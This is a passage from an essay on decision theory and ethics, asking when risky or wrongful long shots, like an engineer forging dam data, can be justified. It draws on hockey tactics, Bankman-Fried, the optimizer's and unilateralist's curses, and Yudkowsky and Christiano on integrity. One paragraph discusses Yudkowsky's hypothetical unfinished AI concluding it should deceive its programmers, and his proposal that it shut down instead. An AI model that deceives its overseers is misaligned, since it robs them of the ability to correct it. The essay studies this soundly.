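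In ice hockey, when both goalies are in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. If one team pulls its goalie for an extra attacker, its own chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%, so on average the move worsens its goal difference. But the league awards points for results, so losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. At these rates, a team one goal down with a minute left has about a 4% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out if it keeps its goalie, and about a 10% chance if it pulls the goalie.

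Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, calculating at each step whether pulling the goalie or keeping him on gave more expected league points. They found that a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two down with 13 minutes left. Coaches usually waited until the last minute or so. Pulling the goalie at the best times, rather than never, is worth about four league points over a season, which would have put two more teams in the playoffs that year. The model assumes evenly matched teams and constant scoring rates. Most of the other studies they reviewed found somewhat later times to be best, but all found that coaches wait too long.

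The proposed explanation is that coaches are rewarded for looking competent as well as for winning. A coach who pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will be blamed, while one who loses 2–1 with the usual tactics can say the team was unlucky. People can evidently be too cautious when they are behind, and a rule against all long shots would make that worse.

But pulling the goalie differs from the forgery. The rules allow it, and the coach can reverse it by putting the goalie back once the scores are level. If it fails, the team loses a game it would probably have lost anyway and starts the next one at 0–0. A team one goal down with ten minutes left should keep its goalie, because it still has time to score in the ordinary way and an early goal into its empty net would waste that time.

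### Double or nothing

In hockey, the risky choice produces a worse result on average but a better chance of success. Conversely, a bet with an excellent average return can make ruin almost certain.

For example, Yudkowsky's reply about log odds uses a bet that doubles everything a player has with probability 51% and otherwise takes it all. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22 times the original stake. But only 0.12% of players, about one in 840, survive all ten rounds. Each survivor has 1,024 times the original stake and everyone else has nothing, so the average comes entirely from the survivors. After 100 rounds the expected value is more than seven times the stake, and the chance of having anything left is effectively zero. Anyone who maximises expected value will still accept every round, because each one raises the expected value by 2%.

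In early 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave money to charity on utilitarian principles. In the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would accept a 51% chance of a second Earth against a 49% chance of losing the only one, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths would not interact, wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real, and then accepted the hypothetical.

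Cowen objected that this would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin-tossing game whose expected payout is infinite because of enormous prizes that hardly anyone wins. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". One player in 840 would have that after ten rounds, fewer would after each further round, and nobody would if the game never stopped.

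FTX collapsed later that year. The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024 described him as a man who would flip a coin for the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen quotes the remark in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). Bankman-Fried's answer to a thought experiment doesn't prove how he ran his business, but the judge also pointed out that the money he had risked was not his to use.

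Whether the bet makes sense depends on how many Earths the player needs. Someone who needs one should never play, someone who needs two should play exactly once, and someone who needs a thousand would have to play ten times. Expected value leaves out this difference because it counts a second Earth as worth as much as the first.

### Gambling for resurrection

All these examples have one person, or one team, who makes the bet and bears the result. Often the two are different people.

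Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" when a leader who is about to lose power takes a risk that might keep them in office but will probably harm everyone else. Suppose a president can end a losing war by giving up one province, but voters will then certainly remove her. If she fights on, she has a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of losing five provinces. Fighting on raises her chance of staying in office from zero to 10%, but it also raises the country's expected loss from one province to four and a half.

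Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, argued that voters usually know less than the leader about whether a war was a reasonable idea, so they have to judge it by how it turns out. The threat of removal after a failure discourages reckless wars, but once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue it when well-informed citizens would end it.

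Goemans and Fey (2008) argued in *Risky but Rational* that this can happen even when nobody is hiding anything, as long as voters, or whoever else keeps a leader in power, cannot promise to forgive a bad result. Their example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. By then Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. They also believed that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because they had refused the political reforms that might have satisfied the working class. Unrestricted submarine warfare might force Britain to negotiate within months, but it would probably bring the United States into the war.

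The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they used the "lost anyway" defence again, asking what he expected by autumn if Germany didn't use its submarines. The campaign began on 1 February, and in the following weeks German submarines sank several American ships and killed American passengers on other ships. On 2 April, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

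Goemans and Fey chose this case because the gamble arguably had a decisive influence on history, and they accept that one example can't replace a rigorous test on many cases. Much of their evidence also comes from the memoirs of men with reputations to defend. But they do show that the "we" in "we have nothing to lose" can mean a whole country or only its rulers. Germany could still have lost less by making peace in 1916, but its ruling class expected to lose everything either way.

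The engineer could make the same mistake. If she designed the dam and its failure will end her career, she may feel that nothing could make things worse, but she would be gambling with the 10% chance of survival that the people in the valley still have.

Experiments on theft show the same split between the actor and everyone else. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023), 1,000 adults played games for points that converted into money. Players could work alone for no gain, cooperate for a small gain, or try to steal from those who cooperated. In one version, a theft had an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing at least 15, so it lost points on average. Some players also paid a cash penalty for every round they spent below 200 points. Being below 200 roughly tripled these players' odds of stealing, but made no difference among players who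 didn't face this penalty.

Stealing could be a sensible gamble for a player who needed 10 points at once, but it took points from other players. In another version of the game, players who started below the line could get back above it honestly by cooperating for about four rounds, and many recovered in that time. In a computer model from De Courson and Nettle (2021), *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, exploiting others was the best move for each agent who was desperate enough. But if about a tenth of the population did it at the start, cooperation stopped, nobody produced a surplus, and the desperate agents remained in that state.

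### When a long shot helps

A long shot is most likely to raise the chance of success when the goal is to reach a threshold, the agent is behind, failure would make nothing worse, and the attempt doesn't use up later chances. Even then, it must be more likely to succeed than the alternatives, as the example of the football team with 20 yards to go shows.

Wrongful long shots often meet the conditions about the threshold and the losing position. For example, the dam either holds or fails, and the team will probably not save it. But some goals only look like thresholds. If a partial repair would make the dam fail slowly enough for half the people in the valley to survive, gambling that repair on a slightly better chance of a complete one could lead to more deaths.

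The usual problems are the harm done if the gamble fails and the loss of later chances. A lie or a theft generally has a victim, who is worse off even if the scheme fails. Because the scheme depends on secrecy, its discovery also does damage that an honest failure would not. The owner of the dam might forgive a failed repair and let the team try again, but he is much less likely to readmit a team that forged its data. The team can't undo that loss of trust the way a hockey team can send its goalie back onto the ice.

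A long shot rarely has to be unethical to be useful. Its variance comes from trying something unpredictable, which can usually be done honestly. Suppose that in the last month the chance that an ordinary repair will save the dam has fallen to 2%. The specialists propose drilling a relief tunnel, which has a 6% chance of saving the dam but will make it fail a week sooner if it doesn't work. If the owner and the people in the valley agreed, the team could drill the tunnel instead, tripling the chance of success without deceiving anyone. An agent who wants to gamble should look for a plan like this before considering a forgery.

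The owner may refuse the tunnel, the device and everything else the team proposes, while the team's chance of finding an ordinary repair falls to 1%. On the earlier figures, forging the data would then nearly double the chance that the dam holds. If those figures are right, the engineer can no longer refuse on the ground that forgery would make the dam less likely to hold, and she would need another reason.

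## Whether people can judge the benefits of wrongdoing accurately

The forgery nearly doubles the dam's chance only if the engineer's figures are right. She knows the device better than anyone, but she also invented it, and she can't show her calculations to the people most likely to find a mistake in them. If people in her position usually overestimate what wrongdoing will gain, her judgment that forging is worthwhile is weak evidence that it is.

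### The plan that looks best

Suppose the engineer thinks of ten schemes for saving the dam and estimates how much each would add to its chance of holding. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But if she chooses the scheme with the highest estimate, she is probably overrating it, because overrating a scheme helps put it at the top of the list.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through their examples. Suppose three options are all worth nothing, and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution. On average, the best-looking option will seem to be worth 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. So if the engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best-looking of ten useless schemes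 will seem to her to add about 3 points on average.

Her estimate for the scheme she picks is at least as high as her estimate for the truly best scheme, but its true value is no higher. She must therefore overrate her pick by at least as much as she overrates the best scheme. Her estimate for the best scheme is right on average, so her estimate for her pick is, on average, either right or too high.

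The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one then usually gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, reported that it weakens more slowly than they had first calculated. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, a person picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22.

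*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that an inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the engineer must choose one of ten schemes and knows equally little about them all, she should still choose the one with the highest estimate. But inflated estimates can mislead her when she compares a scheme she knows little about with one she knows well. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as wide. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

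Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix the estimate with what one would have expected before making it. The weight on the new estimate is

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²),

and the rest of the weight goes on the earlier expectation. Suppose that forgeries like the engineer's lower the chance of success by 2 percentage points on average, with a spread of 1 point. She estimates that hers will raise it by 3 points, but the errors in such estimates have a spread of 2. Her estimate then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the corrected figure is

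0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.

The forgery looked like it would gain 3 points, but her best evidence implies an expected loss of 1. It would be worth considering only if she estimated a gain of more than 8 points. If both quantities are normally distributed, the forgery still has about a 13% chance of helping. Better evidence could also change the answer. If she halved the spread of her errors and still estimated a gain of 3 points, the corrected estimate would be a gain of half a point.

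The −2 is the weak part of the calculation. An engineer who thought that such forgeries usually gained a point would correct the same estimate to a gain of 1.4. As titotal says, nobody sees the true effects of past choices, only estimates of them, so a clumsy correction can add errors. The record is especially poor for forgeries because successful ones tend to stay secret. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If the estimates for all ten of the engineer's schemes depend on the same reading of the dam's strength, a mistake in that reading shifts them all together, and choosing the best scheme inflates its estimate much less.

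In practice people use rougher discounts. titotal reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A discount of that size would rule out many long shots, and the evidence for the engineer's device is weaker still, since no experiment has tested it.

### Errors in the reasoning

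A calculation gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the probability is tiny. If *X* is the outcome and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

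One chance in a thousand that the report is wrong is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal checked papers as closely as the leading ones do. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

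Their paper is about dangers that experts judge unlikely, but estimates of small gains have a similar problem. With the rare fault at 5% instead of 2%, the forgery raised the dam's chance from 10% to 10.6%. If there is also a 6% chance that the engineer has misunderstood the situation so badly that forging would end the team's work and save nobody, the overall chance falls to 9.96%, slightly lower than without the forgery. The same doubt would have reduced a gain of 20 points to about 18.

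This argument is much weaker when there is little left to lose. In the desperate case, where the team's chance is down to 1% and the forgery raises it to nearly 2%, the engineer could be 40% likely to be that badly wrong and still improve the valley's chance. The valley can lose at most its 1% chance, but the harm to other people isn't limited in that way. If the owner believed the report and paid for the device with money meant for another dam's upkeep, the people below that dam might die.

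A flaw in the engineer's reasoning could also mean that the forgery is better than she thinks. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that an estimate of one in a billion can hardly be too high, so nearly any mistake means that the danger is greater. An estimated gain of half a point could easily be too high or too low, so the engineer needs some further reason to expect unpleasant surprises. She probably has one, because she has searched hard for ways in which the device could help and spent less time considering that an inspector might compare two sets of readings or a colleague might talk.

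Under the formula, she should raise the probability of harms she had dismissed as well as that of the rare fault. On the figures above, a one-in-a-billion estimate for the fault would rise to about one in a million, which can seem to favour the long shot, but all the new figures would be guesses about things she had overlooked. Ord and colleagues make a related point about dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two worries cancel because there is no known way for either to happen. A forgery has a well-known way of doing harm, while a one-in-a-billion benefit has hardly more basis than the worry about the pencil.

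Their remedies are to have other people repeat the calculation independently and have a team of critics attack it. Someone planning an honest long shot can do both. The engineer could ask the specialists what they think of the device, but she can't ask them to find the flaws in her plan to deceive the owner without making them accomplices or witnesses.

### Discounting untested plans

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay discounts apparent chances of success much more heavily. It concerns complicated fields where nobody can fully test a plan before relying on it, such as building rocket prototypes or, worse, AI safety. In such a field, he writes, a plan that at first seems 40% likely to work has a 0% chance in real life, and one that seems certain to work, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance.

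His two figures are more consistent if the zero is approximate. If "certain" means a 95% chance, the odds are 19 to 1, and a discount that brings them down to even odds divides them by 19. Dividing the odds of a 40% plan by 19 leaves a chance of about 3%. If "certain" means 99%, the discount divides the odds by 99, which leaves about 0.7%.

A discount of that size could be reasonable. A plan may depend on ten things its author never listed, such as a supplier delivering on time or a valve opening under load. If each independently has a 70% chance of going right, all ten will go right about 3% of the time, and a plan that looked 40% likely to work has about a 1% chance. But Yudkowsky gives no record of how untested plans turned out, and a careful planner may already have allowed for such surprises. If the engineer first guessed 90% and cut it to 40% for that reason, she shouldn't apply the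 whole discount again.

The discount reverses the forgery's effect in the desperate case, where the engineer gives her untried device a 60% chance of holding the dam against the rare fault. Dividing the odds by 19 cuts that to about 7%. The dam's overall chance of holding with the forgery then falls from nearly 2% to 0.93%, slightly below the 1% it had without the forgery. The forgery helps only if the device's chance of holding the dam against the rare fault is above about 11%.

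This assumes that the team's 1% needs no discount, perhaps because it comes from long experience with ordinary repairs. If it is also a guess about something untested, it should be discounted too, and the forgery would then more than triple the dam's chance, though only to about 0.2%. So the rule discounts untried methods but not tried ones, whether or not they are honest. It would cut the specialists' 6% estimate for the relief tunnel to 0.3%.

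The forgery's downsides need less of a discount than its benefits, which counts specifically against it. People have been detecting false documents for centuries, but nobody has ever seen the device hold back water.

### Corrupted judgement and ethical injunctions

Someone with no personal stake in the answer could make all these mistakes. Yudkowsky argued in two 2008 essays, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* and *Ethical Injunctions*, that people also misjudge wrongdoing in their own favour.

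Yudkowsky begins by suggesting that humans inherited a pattern of behavior from ancestors who followed it and left descendants. A rebel may sincerely believe that he would rule better than the corrupt men in power, overthrow them for the good of the tribe, and then behave much as they did. He would feel that taking power would help everyone whether or not it was true.

People's belief that they would do good with power can be poor evidence that they would, even if most of those who would do good believe it. Suppose 1,000 people have a chance to seize power, and ten of them would do good with it. Nine of those ten believe they would, but so do a fifth of the other 990, which is 198 people. Only nine of the 207 people who believe this, or about 4%, are right.

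A person can't easily correct for this bias, because to them it looks like a fact about the world. Yudkowsky calls the condition "corrupted hardware". He proposes deciding in advance on rules against the kinds of act that the bias makes attractive. One of his examples is that, for the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power even when doing so seems to be for the good of the tribe. He calls a rule like this an ethical injunction, meaning that a person keeps it even when they have reasoned that breaking it would be right.

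Yudkowsky defends the rule on consequentialist grounds, although it sounds like a moral constraint. He would give the opposite rule to creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm they did to others by helping themselves. Without it, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen. The case for an injunction therefore depends on which way people's judgement errs, and by how much.

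In *Ethical Injunctions* he explains the idea with an unfinished artificial intelligence, whose goals are incomplete and may contain mistakes. If it concludes that it ought to deceive its programmers, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with its goals. So he would want it to shut down on reaching that conclusion, without first considering whether shutting down was a good idea, because an AI with faulty goals would probably decide that it wasn't. He admitted that he did not know how to express such a rule mathematically, and called it "only a dream" for the time being.

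The engineer is in a similar position. If she concludes that she should deceive the people she works with, she may have found one of the rare cases in which deceiving them is right, or she may have made a mistake. Before she looks at the details, a mistake is more likely.

Yudkowsky gives another reason for injunctions that does not depend on selfishness. Some kinds of act, which he calls "black swan bets", usually turn out tolerably but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the agent never considered. Someone might get away with several and conclude that they are safe. Suppose a certain kind of lie gained one point 19 times out of 20 and lost 50 points the other time. Each lie would lose about a point and a half on average, but a person who told ten would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the 50-point loss.

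Yudkowsky's best argument that people can't reliably allow for these dangers, even when they know about them, is that they would use the same untrustworthy judgement to decide how much to allow. The engineer could halve her estimate for self-interest, halve it again for surprises, and forge the data if the gain was still large enough. But if she badly wants to build the device, she may choose a discount that lets her build it. Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want looser rules. If they were only correcting mistakes, one would expect some of the corrections to make the rules stricter.

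He doesn't claim this settles the matter. He says a person may really have become wiser than the rules they grew up with, but that the wrong time to decide this is when they are tempted to break one. He also doubts that he could endorse absolute injunctions that apply no matter what a person knows.

His evidence is thin, because he offers only a theory about evolution and his experience of people who urged him to act unethically, and doesn't measure how often such people are wrong. The theory is most convincing when the wrongdoer stands to gain power, money or admiration. It is weaker for someone who expects prison if the act fails and no credit if it works. The engineer falls somewhere in between, since people might never learn what she did, but she would see her device built.

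Injunctions also leave the moral question open. Philosophers often imagine a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one innocent person in front of it. Yudkowsky considers it a dodge to reply that no human could ever be as certain of the facts as the story requires. He thinks a mind without the human bias might be right to push if there really were no third option. Someone who believes in moral constraints could disagree with him about that and still accept everything he says about human judgement.

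Another weakness is that people can obey a rule in name while doing what it was meant to prevent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later Q&A post about injunctions described shoplifters who said they weren't really stealing, because the shops had got their goods by exploiting workers. An injunction against misleading the owner would stop the engineer from showing him only the wet-week readings, which an injunction against "forgery" would allow.

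### When many people can act

Even if everyone's judgement were unbiased, a group could still do too many harmful things. Suppose ten engineers could each forge the data, and doing so would be harmful. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would help, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the engineer who is most mistaken about the benefit forges the data.

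Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and gave a simple model of it. Each agent's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

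Their historical example of a clear failure is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Larger groups make this worse when any member can act alone, because whether anyone acts then depends on the highest estimate of the benefits. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it.

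Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an agent ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of their model, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and the errors in agents' estimates have the same spread as the acts' true values. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero, but if four agents could act, each should act only if their own estimate is above zero by more than that spread. If the agents can talk, they can pool what they know or vote, and otherwise each can try to guess how a vote would go.

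How much the engineer should learn from her colleagues depends on why they haven't forged anything. If nine of them had the same evidence, thought about forging the data and concluded that it would do more harm than good, her own estimate is the most optimistic of ten, and she should distrust it. If they never thought of it, she can learn nothing from their inaction. If they refused because they consider forgery wrong whatever it achieves, their refusal reflects their principles and is little evidence about the dam. Another assumption of the model is that everyone's errors are independent. If the ten had trained together and always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody acts would be 5%, as it is for one person.

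Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thought that institutions often deal with the problem. A drug researcher who is too hopeful about a molecule can pass it on to the next stage, because later tests exist to catch dangerous ones. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but society still benefits when they try. He thought the curse matters most for small risks of enormous harm, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies.

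By that reasoning, the engineer's excessive optimism does little harm as long as she is open about it. She can recommend her device as warmly as she likes, because the owner will ask for evidence and the specialists will look for faults. If she forges the data, she removes the check that would have kept her optimism harmless.

### Caution can be biased too

People who refuse to break rules also have reasons to deceive themselves. Keeping the rules is comfortable, and hardly anyone is blamed for a disaster they merely failed to prevent. Hockey coaches leave their goalies on the ice too long for a similar reason. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay complained that talk of unintended consequences can sound like a search for reasons not to break well-loved rules. The commenter wrote that someone who wants to conclude that a rule shouldn't be broken can easily stop looking for further effects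 once they reach that conclusion.

Selection can distort objections as well as plans. If the engineer's cautious colleague estimates ten possible harms and argues from the largest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that the engineer's best-looking scheme is probably overrated. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any member of a group can block a plan. Suppose the relief tunnel is a good idea but needs the consent of all ten specialists, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Each specialist should therefore be less willing to act on a private doubt.

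An injunction can do more harm than good even if most of the people it restrains are wrong. Of the 207 people convinced that they should seize power, nine were right. If each of the nine would save ten lives and each of the other 198 would cause one death, a rule that stopped all of them would save 108 lives overall. If each of the nine would save a hundred lives, the same rule would lead to a net loss of 702. Yudkowsky accepts that following his rules means losing some benefits, as when a person doesn't steal a loaf of bread that would have helped them more than its loss would have hurt the baker. That loss is small, but it might not be when the lives of a thousand people below a dam are at stake.

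He also describes a harder case, directly after proposing that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and eighteen people died. The ferry's watchman had found the saboteurs on board, believed their story that they were escaping from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, thought of warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he says he can't condemn what the saboteurs did.

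*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the case for conformity most directly, arguing that people who act alone have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay adds that societies already punish dissent in many ways, from withholding promotion to execution, so giving people another reason to conform may do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They admit that a principle of conformity might have required Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, to keep quiet.

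A list of heroes can't show how often lone actors are right, because people remember the successes. The four cases also differ from the forgery, because nobody in them wronged an innocent person for a benefit that depended on an improbable theory. Semmelweis argued his case openly, and Petrov held back from an act that could have started a war. Schindler and Tubman deceived the authorities, but they did it to rescue particular people from those authorities, and they could see whether it was working. So although the cases are good evidence against always doing what the majority thinks best, they are weak evidence for trusting one's own estimate of what a wrongful long shot will achieve.

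A group can reduce the downsides of its rules by agreeing on exceptions before anyone needs one. The owner and the team could decide now that any engineer may open the sluice gates without permission once the water passes a red mark on the wall. An engineer who did so would be relying on a mark that everyone can see and nobody painted to suit her. If the engineer thinks a false report would sometimes be justified, she could try to write down the circumstances on an ordinary working day, before she has a device to build, and ask whether she would trust a colleague with the same exception.

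## How trust and integrity affect the chance of success

If the forgery is discovered, the owner shuts the tunnels, the specialists go home, and the ordinary repair ends. People who learn of a forgery also stop believing the forger when she tells the truth, a loss that the figures for the dam have so far left out.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance, on a night of heavy rain, that the dam is in immediate danger. An honest engineer would call him 90% of the time if the dam were in danger and 1% of the time if it were not. When she calls, he should think danger 91% likely, and he opens the gates. But if he knows she forges reports, he may guess that she would also call on 30% of safe nights to get the reservoir lowered. He should then think danger only 25% likely when she calls, and he may leave the gates closed.

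In Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, an imagined reader proposes telling everybody there is more hope than there is, to keep people calm and win resources from supporters. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lied, their words would carry no information, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He expects any rescue to come from an unforeseen opportunity, and someone would then have to get many people to act quickly. He argues that people who had been misled for years would have no reason to believe that person, who would first have to undo the deceptions.

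Such openings are fragile because they usually need several people's help. Suppose the dam's original drawings turn up, and the team can use them only if the owner, two specialists, a steel supplier and a bank all agree. If each of the five is 95% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 77%. If rumours of a forgery cut each person's likelihood of agreeing to 60%, that chance falls to 8%. The team has lost nine-tenths of its chance to use the drawings, even though no single person has become very hostile.

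### Costs that are themselves consequences

Yudkowsky thinks some people see such bad effects at once. When asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, their reputation, and what would happen if everybody robbed banks for causes they liked. They count all of these as consequences, so they conclude that a consequentialist shouldn't rob the bank. Other people count only the money reaching the poor as a consequence. They still think a consequentialist should rob the bank, so they treat the bad effects as objections to consequentialism. Yudkowsky advises these people to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their informal sense of good and bad behaviour. He warns that otherwise they will end up like a film villain whose grand scheme the audience knows will fail.

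Yudkowsky is right that people who justify breaking rules for a good cause leave out some of the downsides, but it doesn't follow that those downsides always outweigh the benefit. He gives no estimates, and robbing a bank to relieve poverty is an easy example because hardly anyone thinks it a promising approach.

"What if everybody did that?" is also an odd item on a list of consequences. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) used A. K. Stout's distinction between two meanings of the question. It may mean that my act will lead other people to copy it, which is a consequence if it is true. Or it may mean that universal copying would be terrible, whether or not anyone will copy me. If nobody learns of the forgery, no other engineer will forge data because of it, so a consequentialist needs a further argument to count the harm of widespread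 forgery against the engineer who did it.

### Choosing as if everyone knew

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) starts from the ordinary method of listing the available acts, thinking through the consequences of each and picking the one he likes best. But he also pretends that picking an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it, even in the past, before they decided how to treat him. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he considers what would have happened had the friend known he would. In many cases the friend would never have told him, and that loss is usually bigger than anything he could gain by talking.

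To apply this to the forged report, the engineer imagines that the owner knew from the start that she would forge data for a 2% chance of being right about the fault. He would not have let her team into the tunnels, and the specialists would not have come, so the team would not have its 10% chance. He would also not believe the report, so he would not pay for the device. Forging then has almost no chance of success, while honesty has a 10% chance. Because a forgery that everyone expects can't work, honesty still does better in the desperate case, where the team's chance has fallen to 1% and plain arithmetic favours forging.

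The rule allows some rule-breaking. If the water is about to top the wall and the engineer opens the gates without permission, an owner who had known she would do so would have wanted her there even more. Christiano thinks that breaking a promise counts against an action but doesn't rule it out, and he will probably lie if declining to answer a question would reveal something he wants to conceal. But he thinks that someone bound only by the literal content of their word is hardly a better ally than someone with no scruples. Showing the owner genuine readings from only one wet week would therefore fail his test as badly as forging readings.

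Christiano pretends that his choice directly determines what people expect of him. This isn't true, but he argues that it should lead to about the same decisions as working through each influence on their expectations separately. Those influences are past dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he would do, and signs of character in his speech and manner. He thinks nearly all of them give him reasons to behave with integrity, and together they account for 100% of what people expect.

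Some of these reasons are causal, since a betrayal changes what people later think of Christiano and of others like him. Others depend on his being predictable. People like him tend to choose as he does, and people who try to predict his actions may get them right. He says some of his reasons count only because he rejects causal decision theory, on which an act should be judged solely by what it causes. He prefers updateless decision theory, on which a person follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning which situation they were in.

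The step about 100% exaggerates the engineer's influence. The owner's opinion of engineers may come mostly from twenty honest ones he has met, and what she does tonight is only a rough guide to what they did. Christiano also argues that a simple policy of integrity is easier to follow than a calculation of exactly when one can skimp on it, and he is happy to give up a little value for that. A commenter on the essay objected that people trust those who keep society's ordinary standards, whatever their private definition of integrity, and that Christiano had not shown his rule to be the best one.

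Christiano also argues that bad behaviour should bring harsher consequences when it is less likely to be discovered. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting Bob's bad behaviour. At 5%, she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter him. She also has about a tenth as much experience of such cases, so each one she catches should change her opinion nearly ten times as much. And people are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they probably won't get caught. If discovery does ten times as much damage to Bob, he loses as much on average at 5% as at 50%.

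This compensation has a limit at the dam, because discovery already ends the team's work and the valley can't lose more than its 10% chance. If the risk of discovery is 5% instead of 20%, the forgery raises the dam's chance from 10% to about 10.5%, which saves about five lives on average. Any further penalty has to fall on somebody else. Suppose discovery would lead the owner of one other failing dam, also with a thousand people below it, to turn away a volunteer team with a 10% chance of success. That would mean an expected loss of 100 lives, and a 5% risk of it means an expected loss of five, which cancels the gain. The engineer's case for the forgery therefore depends on how widely the news would spread, and she is unlikely to have included people at another dam in her calculation.

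Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay, but he thought his attempts to squeeze moral norms into a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated thinking and philosophical error. He had also lost confidence in much of the surrounding theory, though he still considered behaving with integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

### Trust as a prediction

Writing the year after Christiano, Andrew Critch made the argument from predictability alone in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, which begins with a well-known puzzle. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only A, and nothing if he foresaw that you would take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking A alone. Yet the people who take only A end up richer. Critch thinks taking A alone is right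 even if you can see into the boxes, and even if the predictor is perfect only 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise, because a 10% chance at $1,000,000 is worth far more than $1,000.

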